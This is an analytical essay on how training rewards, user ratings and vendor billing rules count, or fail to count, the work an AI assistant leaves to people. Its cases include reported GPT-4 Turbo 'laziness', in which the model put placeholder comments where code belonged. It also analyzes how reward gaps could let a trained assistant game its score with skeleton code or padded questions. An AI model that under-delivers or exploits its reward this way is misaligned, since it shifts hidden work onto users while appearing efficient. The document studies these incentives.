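The user sets one word budget for the assistant's messages and another for their own. Words within the budget carry no penalty. Beyond it, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the budget. With a 100-word budget for the assistant, a 150-word answer would lose half the value of a perfect one. The definition applies these budgets to each message separately, so a short question should carry no penalty, and neither should ten in a row. Yet REVOIR asked more questions when the budgets were larger,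 which would make more sense if the words were added up over the whole conversation.

The main test uses ambiguous general-knowledge questions, a simulated user, and a language model that rates answers from 0 to 1. One of the methods for comparison, ReAct, has the model reason in writing before it decides whether to ask or answer. Another, REIGN, plans like REVOIR but tries to reduce uncertainty about the user's meaning, whether or not this would improve the answer. With Llama-3.1-8B and budgets of 100 and 50 words for the two planning methods, the averages were:

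| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Answer score | Questions + corrections, if the user can object | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.54 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Ask until fairly certain | 3.86 | 0.52 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.54 |
| REIGN | 1.96 | 0.53 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.54 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.56 |

REVOIR's answers scored about as well as ReAct's but took roughly half as many user replies. It was also the only method that asked much less when the user could object. At these budgets, its questions fell from 1.94 to 1.00, but corrections brought total user replies to about 2.2, slightly more than when the user couldn't object. At budgets of 400 and 200 words, total replies fell from 5.6 to 3.9.

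Whether replacing questions with corrections saves the user's time depends on how much work a correction takes. In the spreadsheet example, a wrong guess took nearly five times as much of the user's time as a question. The gap would be smaller for a short factual answer, which is quick to reread. REVOIR's cost function assigns zero cost to both corrections and replies to questions when they are 50 words or shorter.

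The plan also fails if the user doesn't notice the error. Nine people read some of the conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with only 8 of the simulated user's 18 rejections. In six of the other ten, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with the meaning the reader was supposed to have in mind. Real users may therefore accept some wrong answers that REVOIR relies on them to correct.

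REVOIR saves the user's time partly by using more computing, which its cost function doesn't count. When the first answer was final, REVOIR used about 10,600 tokens per conversation, compared with 2,600 for ReAct. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra, the difference would cost about 21 cents. With the timings from the spreadsheet example and the user's time valued at $30 an hour, asking 1.9 fewer questions would save about 56 cents. On these assumptions, the extra computing would be worthwhile, and much more so with a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B.

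Additional reasoning without such a plan didn't have the same effect. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini used ReAct with reasoning effort set above low, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't improve consistently. The model seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to decide whether to ask.

In a second test, REVOIR planned cooking tasks in a simulated household, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions in this setting satisfied about 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Each question lowered the score by only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1, so this result is evidence for the benefit of choosing questions well rather than of charging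 for them.

### What each reward leaves free

All three rewards count some of what the assistant writes and some of what the user does, but they leave different gaps:

| Cost | Berant and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | REVOIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an answer | Charged per word | Charged per token, up to a limit | Charged only over budget |
| Reading a question | Same charge whatever its length | Charged like an answer | Charged only over budget |
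| Returning to reply | Charged once per question | Charged once per reply | Free |
| Writing a reply | Free | Charged per token, at a low rate | Charged only over budget |
| Finding the relevant part of an answer | Free | Free | Free |
| Noticing an error | Free | Free | Free |
| Hidden reasoning or drafts | Free | Free | Free |

Under Berant and colleagues' reward, an assistant loses up to 5 points for each word in its answer but nothing for extra words in its question to the user. It could therefore shorten the answer by listing several possible meanings in the question and having the user choose. The trained assistant did something like this after a user asked when Frontier, a telephone company, had taken over Verizon in California. It asked a 22-word question about whether the user meant the landline business or another kind of takeover, then gave a three-word final answer.

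The assistant also got that answer wrong, giving April 1, 2017 instead of April 1, 2016. Because two of the three words match, the answer scores 67 points out of 100 before penalties. A person relying on the date would have to discover the mistake later, and the reward accounts for that work only through the missing 33 points.

In all three cases, there is no penalty for making the user find the relevant part of an answer that covers several meanings, because the simulated user already knows what it is looking for. The effect is clearest in REVOIR's tests, where the rating model doesn't deduct points for covering extra meanings. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering directly with some reasoning, scored higher than every interactive method that used the same model. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named actors from five versions of the story in about 75 words. REVOIR's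 planner would not penalize an answer of that length, since it is within the 100-word budget.

The tests do more to keep the assistant from getting credit for work it leaves to the user. Berant and colleagues discard training conversations in which more than half of the words in the user's final answer are missing from the assistant's reply. Zeng and colleagues run unit tests on the assistant's own program and instruct the simulated user not to write code. A skeleton can't earn full credit under either rule, but one that passes some of the unit tests still earns part of the coding score. The user in these experiments never finishes the job, so the results don't measure how much work a person would still have to do under a joint charge.

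## Recorded sessions with human users

Researchers who train assistants on a joint charge for assistant output and user labor usually choose the rates themselves. Recorded sessions with people offer a way to estimate these rates instead, because people can score a session when it ends. The recordings can also show whether people notice when an assistant leaves work to them.

### Fitting the weights to satisfaction

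Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, developed this approach at AT&T Labs for spoken dialogue systems. They score a conversation as

Performance = αN(κ) − Σ wᵢN(cᵢ)

κ measures task success, each cᵢ is a cost such as the number of utterances or repairs, and α and the wᵢ are weights. N puts all the measures on one scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which is a measure of spread.

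κ compares the facts that the user and the system exchanged with the facts the task required, and corrects for luck. If 80% of the facts match and 8% would match by chance, κ is (0.80 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or 0.78.

To set the weights, the researchers ask users how satisfied they were. Linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the ratings from success and costs. The researchers drop any measure that doesn't improve the prediction and refit the rest. After that, the formula can predict satisfaction without a survey.

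Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data from 16 users of two train timetable systems. System A stops to confirm what it heard, while System B confirms it in the course of its next question. A has higher task success, with a κ of 0.83 against 0.66, but its conversations contain an average of 27 repair utterances against 10 for B, and its users are less satisfied. The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so B scores higher overall. In the original units, one repair utterance lowers the score as much as a drop of about 0.055 in κ. This ratio is estimated from the users' ratings, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

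The regression dropped the total number of utterances because long conversations also had many repairs, so counting both added little to the prediction. This is fine for predicting ratings, but an assistant trained on the fitted formula could make conversations longer without penalty, provided the extra utterances weren't repairs. The formula also gives no weight to work that users don't notice or that doesn't lower their ratings.

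Walker and colleagues warn against assuming that a fitted formula applies to other systems or tasks. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a test on three real systems, for email, voice dialing and train schedules. Formulas fitted on one system predicted ratings much better for the train system than for voice dialing. The method also couldn't distinguish between user groups, which may well have different exchange rates.

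### Quality minus cost

Imai and colleagues adapt PARADISE to compare sessions on the same task. They use 228 sessions from Collaborative Gym, in which people worked with an agent to plan a trip, analyze a table or write the related-work section of a research paper. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The main analyses cover the 184 sessions that produced a finished result. Imai and colleagues also collected 42 sessions in which university students used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large set of ChatGPT conversations and present the result in a chart.

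A language model rates each final product from 1 to 5 to give its quality, Q. The cost, C, is the user's tokens plus half of the agent's. Productivity is

P = z(Q) − z(C)

where z does the same job as N in PARADISE, separately for each task. There is no regression, so one standard deviation of cost always cancels one of quality. The exchange rate therefore depends on how much the sessions in the sample happen to vary.

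Among travel plans with the top quality rating, the cost ranged from 854 to 60,324 weighted tokens, a factor of 70.6. The highest-cost session would have taken the user nearly seven hours at the timings from the spreadsheet example, even if the whole cost came from reading. More likely, the user skimmed, or the count includes text that nobody read, so the range in actual labor was probably much smaller. In the Collaborative Gym tasks, the productivity ranking hardly changes if the cost counts only the agent's tokens (correlation 0.96), so the measure mostly reflects how much the agent wrote.

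The correlation between quality and cost was +0.55 for related work, +0.27 for travel planning, −0.13 for table analysis and −0.48 for the charts. Imai and colleagues conclude that a uniform penalty on length would be wrong, because longer sessions can reflect useful work on some tasks.

Their own formula has much the same problem. If quality and cost are roughly linearly related, with correlation r, a session whose cost is one standard deviation above average has an expected quality r standard deviations above average. Its expected productivity is therefore r − 1, which can't be positive. Even for related work, where more interaction went with better results, it is −0.45. A high-cost session can still score well if its quality is high enough, but lower-cost sessions score higher on average on every task.

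The negative correlation for charts may also reflect the students' skill more than the assistant's performance. A student who programs well needs less help and probably produces a better chart. The cost includes the chat but not the time a student spends writing or fixing code outside it, so an assistant that supplied only a code skeleton would look productive if the student could finish it.

### Who asks and who repairs

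Imai and colleagues compared the most productive quarter of sessions with the least productive quarter, 59 in each. GPT-5.1 labeled what the user and the agent did in each turn. "Probing" means asking a question to clarify or redirect the work.

| Behavior | Per session, most productive | Per session, least productive | Per 100 turns, most productive | Per 100 turns, least productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
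| User repairs | 0.22 | 0.83 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| User clarifies | 0.27 | 0.63 | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| User follows up | 3.05 | 6.02 | 40.1 | 50.8 |
| User states an assumption | 0.31 | 1.37 | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| Agent probes | 1.81 | 1.81 | 50.6 | 24.5 |

The paper's main text instead gives the agent's probing rates as 44% and 27% of turns, but the direction of the difference is the same. Imai and colleagues conclude that in productive sessions the agent asks early and the user confirms, while in unproductive sessions the user has to clarify and repair.

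The counts per session are weak evidence for this. Low cost is part of the productivity score, so the most productive sessions are short almost by definition, and short sessions have less room for repairs. Counting per turn reduces the gap in repairs from nearly fourfold to twofold and almost eliminates the gap in user clarifications. The remaining difference in repairs would be unlikely to arise by chance if it were the only one tested (p = 0.01), but Imai and colleagues tested 31 rates. The difference in how often users had to state their assumptions is stronger evidence.

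The agents asked the same number of questions in productive and unproductive sessions. Their probing rate was higher in productive sessions because those sessions had fewer turns. The higher rate isn't evidence that asking more questions makes a session productive, although it suggests that the questions in unproductive sessions achieved less.

Imai and colleagues also found that agents probed in 48% of turns in the first 30% of productive sessions, compared with 31% in unproductive ones. This may be evidence for asking early, but session length also affects the comparison. The counts and rates imply about four agent turns in a productive session and seven in an unproductive one, so the first 30% covers roughly one turn and two turns, respectively. If agents in both groups often opened with a question and asked fewer afterward, the shorter sessions would show a higher early rate.

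Even a clear difference wouldn't establish the cause, as Imai and colleagues acknowledge. A hard request can lead to both a long session and many repairs, whatever the agent asks. Probing and productivity were correlated only in the related-work (0.35) and travel-planning (0.24) tasks, with correlations close to zero in the other two.

The quality score also doesn't account for preferences the user never wrote down. For a travel plan, the judge sees the original request and the final itinerary, so an agent that guessed instead of asking could get full marks for a trip the traveler doesn't want. If the traveler didn't object during the session, the measured user effort would also be low.

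### More agent text and less typing

The weight a cost formula gives the agent's tokens can decide which agent looks cheaper. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, ran a travel-planning task in the same Collaborative Gym environment, but with GPT-4o playing the user. Their results show what a cost formula would reward, but because the user was simulated, they are not evidence about how people behave. They compared an agent that chooses its next action directly with one that first decides whether to message the user, work on the plan or wait. Plan quality is the average of two pass rates, one for common sense and one for the user's constraints.

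| Model | Decides first whether to message? | Agent tokens | User tokens | Plan quality (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 4,540 | 4,386 | 0.44 |
| | Yes | 11,424 | 1,914 | 0.64 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | No | 7,719 | 541 | 0.67 |
| | Yes | 10,706 | 678 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | No | 4,318 | 5,128 | 0.48 |
| | Yes | 10,483 | 4,926 | 0.50 |

With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the extra step more than doubled the agent's tokens, cut the user's by more than half and produced better plans. A token penalty would count against this improvement, and so would Imai and colleagues' measure, which rises from 6,656 to 7,626. The extra step lowers the weighted total only if an agent token counts for less than about 0.36 of a user token; the ratio in the spreadsheet example was 0.2. Some of the additional tokens are probably planning notes that a user would never read.

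The extra step did not help the newer Claude 4.0 Sonnet, and both the user and the agent wrote more. Shen and colleagues also estimated that if the user gave up after too many rounds without progress, the plan would be 21% worse with the simpler Claude 4.0 agent and 35% worse with the one that had the extra step. A user who quits early gets an unfinished plan, so a slow start can leave them with work to do.

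Shen and colleagues object to treating all user effort as something to minimize. Someone analyzing survey data may need to work through it to know what to ask next, and a student who receives finished homework may learn little from it. Imai and colleagues agree that when learning is the goal, quality should measure what the student learned. Otherwise, a formula that subtracts the student's effort would give a higher score for giving away the answer.

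### Do ratings fall when cost rises?

If people resent extra work, they should give lower ratings to costlier sessions of the same quality. Imai and colleagues tested this for six kinds of rating:

| Rating | Task | Correlation with cost at equal quality | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Collaborative Gym | −0.24 | 184 |
| Communication | Collaborative Gym | −0.14 | 41 |
| Quality of the outcome | Collaborative Gym | −0.04 | 155 |
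| Speed | Charts | −0.07 | 42 |
| Effectiveness | Charts | +0.13 | 42 |
| Confidence in the result | Charts | +0.41 | 42 |

Only satisfaction fell reliably as cost rose, and the relationship was weak. Students with longer chats were more confident in their charts, even though the charts were no better. Imai and colleagues suggest that the students saw the cost as an investment. The longer chats may also have helped students understand their own analysis, which would be a decent reason for confidence even if it didn't improve the score.

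The ratings were barely correlated with quality either (between −0.09 and +0.14). This may be partly due to errors in the judge's scores, which agreed only moderately well with the researchers' own (correlations of 0.68 and 0.74).

It's also unclear whether satisfaction fell because of long replies or because of work the agent left to the user, since the cost measure combines the agent's text with the user's. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary who does a piece of work while keeping the result the same. People can misjudge even the total time a task takes. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and others in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI but believed they were 20% faster.

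### Good and bad questions in search

Search engine studies provide more controlled evidence because researchers can choose which clarifying questions people see. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave 89 people web-search tasks, such as gathering information about Bellevue, Washington. Some saw an ordinary results page, while the others saw one that also included a question with clickable answers. For the Bellevue task, a good question was which Bellevue they meant, with five to choose from, and a bad one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

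The table shows averages for three kinds of session. A session could contain other questions besides the pair that puts it in a row.

| Session | Time | Correct results found | Satisfaction (1–5) | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 67 s | 1.86 | 3.33 | 25% |
| A bad question after another bad one | 121 s | 2.61 | 2.97 | 48% |
| A good question after another good one | 123 s | 2.82 | 3.33 | 65% |

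Sessions with questions took nearly twice as long, but part of the difference comes from how the researchers sorted the sessions, as with repairs in short sessions. Each new question appeared only after another search or a click on an answer, so a session with two questions had to include at least two searches. Sessions without questions averaged 1.83 searches.

The two rows with questions are easier to compare. Sessions in both took almost the same time, but people were less satisfied when the questions were bad. The 0.36-point gap could partly be chance, since the standard deviation between sessions was about 1.2. Still, it suggests that people react more to whether a question is useful than to how long it takes. They clicked an answer 26% of the time when they saw a bad question and 63% of the time when they saw a good one.

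Sessions with repeated bad questions got more positive helpfulness ratings than sessions with no questions, even though satisfaction was lower. Training an assistant on satisfaction would therefore favor asking no question over asking a bad one, while training it on helpfulness might do the reverse.

Zou and colleagues also found that showing only good questions led to shorter sessions, better search results and higher satisfaction than always showing a question. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern from another large user study. Good questions helped, but poor and middling ones did harm, so people might have been better off without those.

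These studies probably understate the burden of a bad question in a chat. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that search engine users can skip the question and go straight to the results. When an assistant asks before answering, the user has no results to use instead.

People will answer a lot of questions. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people looking for a product answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and 66% to 84% found the system helpful. Some stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of the answers contradicted the product's description.

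Asking the user a question saves less time when the user sometimes answers wrongly. In the spreadsheet example, asking is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong guess is above 21%. If 15% of the user's answers also led to the wrong script, that threshold would rise to about 36%. At a 40% chance of a wrong guess, asking would then save only 6 or 7 seconds instead of 32. Simulations in which the user always answers correctly leave out this effect.

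### Training on people's ratings

*Kolab* (2026), a benchmark based on professionals' work with AI agents, raises the possibility of using ratings as a training signal. A model that could infer the ratings from a record of the work alone could act as a reward model, scoring each step for an assistant in training. The assistant would then learn to avoid whatever lowers the ratings, which is not necessarily what creates the most work for the user.

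The result of applying PARADISE's method to Imai and colleagues' data would depend heavily on the survey question. Fitting to the Collaborative Gym satisfaction ratings would penalize cost but give almost no credit for quality as the judge scored it, so an assistant could score higher by ending the session quickly with a poor plan. Fitting to the students' confidence would reward cost, so an assistant could score higher by making the chat longer. Adding a separate measure of quality would help with the poor plan but not with the longer chat.

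Evidence from search suggests that satisfaction ratings could discourage useless questions, which people notice at once. Leftover work is harder for ratings to capture because much of it comes after the rating. A traveler may rate an itinerary highly, then discover a missed connection a month later. The ratings in CollabLLM's user study didn't cover the work of merging text, so they couldn't have trained the assistant to do it.

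People may also notice the work and not mind it. Someone who finishes a skeleton script may feel capable and give the assistant a good rating, even after spending twice as long as they needed to. A developer could wait to ask for the rating until the user has taken the trip or run the script, and could also record the time spent on the job. But fewer people would respond by then, and it would be harder to tell which of the assistant's replies had caused the trouble.

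## Deployed products: short answers, billing rules and review work

People who use an assistant every day have more chances to discover unfinished work than participants who rate a single session, and vendors sometimes confirm what their customers report. Such cases can show that assistants leave work undone in ordinary use, but outsiders can't tell whether a token penalty caused it unless the vendor explains how it trained the model, which vendors seldom do.

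### Code with parts missing

In November and December 2023, some developers complained that GPT-4 had become lazy and was writing incomplete code, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) effectively confirmed the problem by announcing a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo meant to reduce cases of "laziness" in which the model doesn't complete a task. OpenAI didn't say what had caused the problem or what it had changed.

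The developer of aider, a coding assistant that applies a language model's edits to the user's files, built a test for whether models leave placeholder comments in place of code. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes the test's 89 tasks, which are taken from nine popular Python projects. In each task, the model has to move a function out of a class without changing what the function does. A script then checks that the moved function is about as long as the original, so a version with a comment such as "…include original method body…" in place of the code fails.

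With aider's usual edit format, the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks and left placeholder comments in 12 tasks. When aider asked for the edits as a unified diff, a standard way of listing changed lines, the model passed 61% and left placeholder comments in 4. With the usual format, about 71 tasks failed and at most 12 of those failures involved a placeholder, so the pass rates mostly reflect other mistakes.

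Both runs used the same model, so its training can't fully explain how often it left code out. Aider's developer suspects that because programs usually read diffs, the format makes the model less likely to leave informal instructions for a person. He also tried telling the model that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000, which lowered the scores. Saying that the user had no hands was a crude way of telling the model that any missing code would be a burden, because the user couldn't type it.

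aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found that OpenAI's fix, the new preview, did better than the old one on the same test with the usual edit format but worse with unified diffs. A later model, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, seemed much more prone to leaving code out than either preview, according to aider (2024).

Neither OpenAI nor aider connects any of this to a token penalty. Programmers often abbreviate unchanged code when they write for one another, so a model could pick up the habit from its training text. The remaining work was also lighter than in the spreadsheet example, because someone had to copy existing code into place rather than fill in a skeleton with new code.

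### A word limit in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to three changes. One was a line that Anthropic added to the agent's standing instructions on April 16. It limited text between tool calls (the steps in which the agent reads files or runs commands) to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

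Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to see each one's effect. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the word limit on April 20. This is better evidence of cause than the GPT-4 Turbo complaints because it compares the same models with and without the word limit. But the cause is an instruction, which takes effect without training. Anthropic says it also trained Opus 4.7 to be less wordy but doesn't describe the method. It may have used a token penalty, though this is unconfirmed.

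Anthropic doesn't say whether the affected code was unfinished or wrong. The limits applied to the agent's comments on its work, and presumably not to the code it wrote into files. Anthropic also says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so some of the words the limits removed may have been helping the model work. In that case, the shorter text would have left users with more mistakes to repair.

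Some complaints began in early March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and the word limit can't explain those. Before the change, users had waited so long for some replies that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster for most tasks and only slightly less capable. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after users said they would rather have the more capable setting by default. This suggests that extra mistakes bothered them more than extra waiting, although users who were happy with faster replies had less reason to write in.

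The remaining change was meant to save tokens when a user resumed a session after an hour's break, by deleting the agent's old reasoning once. A bug deleted it again on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, which made more work for users, and Anthropic believes the bug also used up their usage limits faster.

### What a question adds to the bill

Some vendors' billing rules for assistants also resemble the one-sided penalties used in training. Under the older plans for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, GitHub counts each prompt the user sends as one "premium request", multiplied by a rate for the chosen model, and doesn't count the steps the assistant takes on its own. A $10 monthly plan includes 300 requests, and additional ones cost 4 cents each. If the assistant stops to ask a question, the user's answer counts as a new prompt.

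Cursor used to include 500 requests a month. A reply in its forum thread *What are premium requests?* confirms that every chat message counted as one request.

Cursor and GitHub have since moved toward charging for tokens. In June 2025, Cursor switched to a monthly allowance of $20, spent at model developers' prices. Truell (2025), in *Clarifying our pricing*, explains that the hardest requests cost about ten times as much as simple ones. GitHub followed on June 1, 2026, because a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same amount (GitHub, 2026).

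The table applies both rules to the four replies from the spreadsheet example. Each request costs 4 cents, output tokens cost what OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra, and the user's time is worth $30 an hour. The table leaves out input tokens and hidden reasoning.

| Reply | Bill by request | Bill by output token | User's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 5.6¢ | 4.2¢ | $1.57 |
| Ask first | 8.0¢ | 3.2¢ | $1.30 |
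| Both meanings | 4.0¢ | 6.0¢ | $2.00 |
| Skeleton | 4.0¢ | 0.8¢ | $4.00 |

As with the corresponding training penalties, asking costs the most under request billing and the skeleton costs the least under token billing. But the user's time is worth far more than either bill, so a customer who counts both should still prefer to be asked. A charge of 4 cents per request raises the threshold for asking from a 21% chance of a wrong guess to only about 23%, or to about 39% with a model that uses ten requests per prompt.

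An allowance can make a request feel more expensive than 4 cents. Three hundred requests a month is about 14 per working day, and a customer who runs out must either pay extra or use a more basic model until the month ends. From July 2025, a whole session with GitHub's agent for longer jobs used one request, however complex the task or however many files the agent changed (GitHub, 2025). Under GitHub's later rules, each comment the user sends to redirect the agent during a session uses another request.

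Under token billing, the price of a question depends on how much conversation came before it. At OpenAI's prices, reprocessing 100,000 tokens of earlier messages and files costs 10 cents at the discounted rate for reused text and $1 at the full rate. A Claude Code session loses its stored text once it has been idle for more than an hour, so a reply sent after that can cost much more than an immediate one. Microsoft advises users of its VS Code editor to start a new chat for each new task so that they don't pay to process irrelevant history. This saves tokens, but the user has to decide what the assistant still needs to know.

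### Whose incentive

When a vendor charges per request, a longer reply costs it more without raising its income, so it gains from short replies and extra rounds of messages, while the customer gains from complete replies and few questions. GitHub says it had absorbed much of the rising cost of long sessions. Token billing passes that cost to the customer, who then has more reason to keep replies short.

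A billing rule can change how a model behaves only if someone changes the model's instructions or tools, or if its developer adds a similar charge to the training reward. Cursor offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as well as its own, so the company that bills the user often isn't the one that trained the model.

GitHub moved monthly subscribers to token billing, while annual subscribers could keep paying by request. Comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of the billing change, because customers had chosen their own plans and GitHub raised the request multipliers for annual subscribers on the same day. Even a clean comparison would show only how customers respond to a price, because both groups could use models with the same training.

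### Several exchanges for one request

Some customers found a way to have a conversation without paying for each message. GitHub didn't charge for tool calls, and an assistant can use a tool to ask the user something. Glama, a directory of add-ons for AI assistants, lists one that lets the assistant open a feedback window before it finishes its reply. The user types an answer there, and the work continues under the same request. The listing describes this as a workaround that lets users go through several rounds of feedback without using more requests.

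*Interactive Feedback MCP*, a guide to a tool of this kind, gives users a standing instruction for their assistant to call the feedback tool whenever it is about to finish, and to keep calling it until the user leaves the answer blank. Mindspark's *Ask Questions* (2026) presents a similar tool for Copilot, with multiple-choice and free-text questions, as a way to use fewer premium requests.

Copilot soon had its own version, an experimental "Ask Questions" tool listed among the January 2026 updates in a copy of its changelog on CoCalc. Bitovi's training guide, *Tools & Asking Questions*, explains that the user can answer without starting a new message. Those answers should have been free under GitHub's rule for counting requests.

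With such a tool, request billing no longer discourages questions, and the standing instruction can produce too many of them. An assistant that must check in before finishing interrupts the user at least once per task, even if nothing is unclear. In the spreadsheet example, asking an unnecessary question through the tool instead of in chat would save 4 cents but still take 30 cents' worth of the user's time. A turn penalty in training would also fail to discourage such questions if it counted chat messages but not answers given through a tool.

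Token billing removes most of the saving because the assistant must reprocess the conversation whether the answer arrives through a tool or as a new message.

### More code than people can check

An assistant can also create work by producing too much when its output is cheap for the person requesting it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that did not limit spending on AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before the company merges it.

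The study by He and colleagues covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to control for company-wide trends. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The preferred estimate is that AI use increased output 1.46-fold, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

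Total volume rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

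If these shares cover roughly the same months as the volume figures, the number of pull requests with written human comments still rose by about two-thirds, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers as a group therefore did more work, though the average pull request got less of their attention. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

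Pull requests labeled as written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Much of that time may be waiting rather than work. The AI-labeled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments, a smaller difference but a more direct sign of extra effort.

The target counted merged code but not the labor of reviewing it. Developers do not seem to have exploited this by splitting the same work into more pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Output also changed little when the company announced the target and rose mainly as individual developers used AI more. He and colleagues therefore attribute the increase mostly to the tools rather than to the target. Any pressure from the target was on employees, and the study does not cover the rewards used to train the models.

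One person may save time by using the assistant while another has to check its work. If a developer uses it to produce twice as many changes and a colleague reviews them, timing only the developer leaves out the colleague's labor.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. But both measures count only faults that somebody noticed, and a growing share of the code had no human reviewer.

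## What a joint account must include

The company that He and colleagues studied set a target for merged code that didn't count reviewers' time. The joint rewards researchers have tried for assistants cover more than that, but still omit some of the user's work. A developer can close most of these gaps, but closing one sometimes opens another, so it makes sense to check each part of the account against the easiest way to evade it.

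### Credit for finished work

If work left to the user doesn't count against the assistant's score, a skeleton reply can outscore every other reply. A developer can prevent this either by having the simulated user finish the job and deducting points for that effort, or by scoring only what the assistant delivered, so that an unfinished script fails.

Zeng and colleagues chose the second way, scoring only what the assistant shows or submits. This simple method works as long as the score has no partial credit. CollabLLM has a less obvious gap because Wu and colleagues extract the final document from the whole conversation before comparing it with the target article. If extraction joins pieces from different turns, the assistant gets credit for a merged document that the user never received. Scoring a single message would close this gap.

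Crediting only delivered work can also be too strict. Suppose the assistant doesn't know the name of the customer file. It can leave a marked blank at the top of the script, which the user fills in within 10 seconds, or it can ask, which takes 36 seconds in the spreadsheet example. The blank is better for the user, but the script will fail a test that runs it as delivered. Charging for the user's finishing work would correctly favor the blank.

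That charge is accurate only if the simulated user who finishes the work is about as capable as the real one. A language model can easily write the missing rule for duplicates, but the real user may be unable to. Training would then record 450 tokens of work and a success, even though the user has no working script. Until developers have data on how long people take to finish such jobs and how often they fail, it is probably safer to credit only the work the assistant delivers.

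Neither rule suits a task where the user ought to do the work, such as a student's essay. The charge for leftover work should then be zero for the parts the student means to write, and the task score should come from a later test that the student takes without the assistant. The user has to choose this exemption, in the request or in a setting, because an assistant that could classify anyone as a learner could hand work back without being charged.

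### Getting the rates wrong

An account can cover every cost and still favor the skeleton. Suppose a developer counts all the tokens both sides write, including the user's leftover work, but ignores the time it takes to come back and reply. The table gives the totals for the spreadsheet example when a user token counts the same as an assistant token and when it counts five times as much.

| Reply | Assistant tokens | User tokens | Total at 1 to 1 | Total at 5 to 1 |
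|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 840 | 16 | 856 | 920 |
| Ask first | 630 | 20 | 650 | 730 |
| Both meanings | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Skeleton | 150 | 450 | 600 | 2,400 |

When user and assistant tokens count equally, the skeleton has the lowest total. Its lead over asking is 50 tokens, compared with 480 under a plain token penalty, so this joint account works like a token penalty about a tenth as strong. The skeleton no longer has the lowest total once a user token counts for more than about 1.12 assistant tokens.

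A weak incentive in the wrong direction can still do harm. GRPO magnifies small differences in reward when every conversation in a group succeeds, so a lead of 50 tokens can affect training as much as a lead of 480. If Zeng and colleagues charged for leftover work at their coding rate for user tokens, which is a thirteenth of the rate for assistant tokens, the skeleton would win easily. The rule about credit, rather than the effort charge, therefore keeps skeletons from winning.

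The price of a reply causes similar trouble in the other direction. Let b be the number of seconds a user loses in returning to the conversation. A question then takes 26 + b seconds, a wrong guess adds 160 + b, and asking saves time when the chance of a wrong guess is above

(26 + b) / (160 + b)

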